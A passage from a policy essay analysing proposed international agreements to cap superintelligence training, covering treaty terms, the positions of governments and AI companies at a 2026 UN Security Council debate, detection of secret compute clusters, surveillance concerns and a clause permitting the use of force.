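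The length of the agreement raises a similar problem. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it has no connection with whether AI has become safe. It would be much more relevant to require a condition such as expert agreement that researchers can control superintelligence, but the parties could easily dispute whether that condition had been met. Finke proposes a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

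A fixed term would give a lot of power to the state most eager to build, which could refuse an extension. The superintelligence agreement has no end date, and either of the two council members can block a relaxation, so this favors the more cautious one. But either can also block a stricter threshold. The head of the technical body could lower the limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

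### What governments and companies want

The UN Security Council discussed AI and international security on 23 September 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control superintelligence (News, *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'*, 2026). He saw no reason to pause development and wanted each country to make its own laws.

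China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a consensus-based global governance system with technical standards and emergency measures, the Russian technology site CNews reports. Fu also urged countries to promote open-source AI and accused "certain major powers" of seeking digital hegemony, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework.

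Fu did not propose a limit on training, although some reports say Fu called for restrictions. China's position is much closer to the CIGI convention than to the superintelligence agreement, which would put two governments in charge instead of the UN. The agreement would also ban the publication of methods for training more capable general models, which open-source developers depend on.

Donald Trump's position has varied. NDTV Profit's *Trump Says US, China Want To Leave AI Exactly Where It Is* reports that on 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, with the US Justice Department as the guardrail. After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told NBC News that both of them saw some guardrails as positive, B.T. reported. But at the Asia-Pacific summit there the same day, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according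 to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). These statements are compatible if Trump would accept a deal with Xi but not an international regulator. The superintelligence agreement would still be hard for him to accept, because it would bring Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

Other governments were more favourable. France's foreign minister called for an international framework to regulate AI, and Britain's said that protecting the public cannot be left to technology companies (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). Many poorer countries care more about getting access to the technology. Later that autumn, a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, to approve a Russian resolution on sharing AI and preventing monopolies, according to CNews. The resolution explicitly excludes military uses.

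The companies want common rules, but mostly narrower ones than these drafts contain. At the Security Council, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to do this. Amodei also called for ways to assess frontier models and verify compliance, which would add more than the ban because the convention has no inspectors. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks.

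By July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Governments could build such tools without first agreeing on a limit, so the signatories were asking for much less than a treaty.

Scher and colleagues recognise that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they propose working towards the agreement gradually. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure lines between officials and notify each other of very large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The new incident channel resembles one of these early steps, but neither government has said that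 it wants to negotiate limits.

### Lost leads, secret programmes and the use of force

American officials could object that the United States would give up its lead in AI by joining a treaty. Companies could keep using their existing models, so the lead would not disappear at once, but they could no longer extend it. The draft also presumes that sales of AI chips between parties will be approved, so the United States would have to abandon much of its effort to keep advanced chips from China, though it would keep a veto over sales of chip-making equipment.

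The proposal's reply is that a lead is worthless if the winner builds something nobody can control. This is a good answer for people who share the proposal's estimate of the danger. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A government that thinks the danger is much smaller, or expects its own engineers to solve the problem in time, has little reason to accept the agreement.

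Secret programmes are a more practical problem. According to the paper, intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s from its size and electricity use, might find one with 1,000, and would probably struggle to find clusters of fewer than 100. But 1,000 chips could reach the limit in 12 days. In a year, they could perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, some 30 times the limit. By the paper's estimate, smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so sales records would not reveal every cluster.

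The proposed agreement would combine many methods of detection, including interviews with researchers, inspections and asylum for whistleblowers. Its limit on training is set well below the level judged dangerous, so a single hidden run just above the limit should not be a catastrophe. This margin shrinks whenever somebody finds a more efficient way to train. The agreement would probably detect a large secret programme but miss some small ones, so it would be safe only as long as small programmes could not produce anything dangerous.

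Scher and colleagues also discuss the fear that the agreement would help authoritarian governments by centralising computing and tracking researchers. They answer that without it, between one and ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology ever built. They suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers and transparency. Their comparison assumes that someone will soon build a superintelligence that obeys its owners. If that is decades away, the agreement would impose surveillance long before it prevented such a concentration of power.

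The power to attack is the hardest part of the draft to justify. Its authors argue that states will act against a mortal threat whether or not a treaty allows it, and that clear rules would deter violations and make abuse less likely. They cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 as a precedent. But the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and states disagree about how far it permits them to strike first. A country outside the agreement would not have consented to Article XII, so it would keep its legal protection from attack.

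A party could also attack before anyone else had examined its evidence. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that no longer existed, and a hidden training run would be much harder to confirm than a chemical weapons plant. The council would review each attack afterwards, but by consensus, so the United States or China could block any criticism of its own strike. Neither is likely to bomb the other's data centres, because both have nuclear weapons. The threat of force would therefore fall mainly on weaker states, although the two council members are best able to build what the agreement is meant to prevent.
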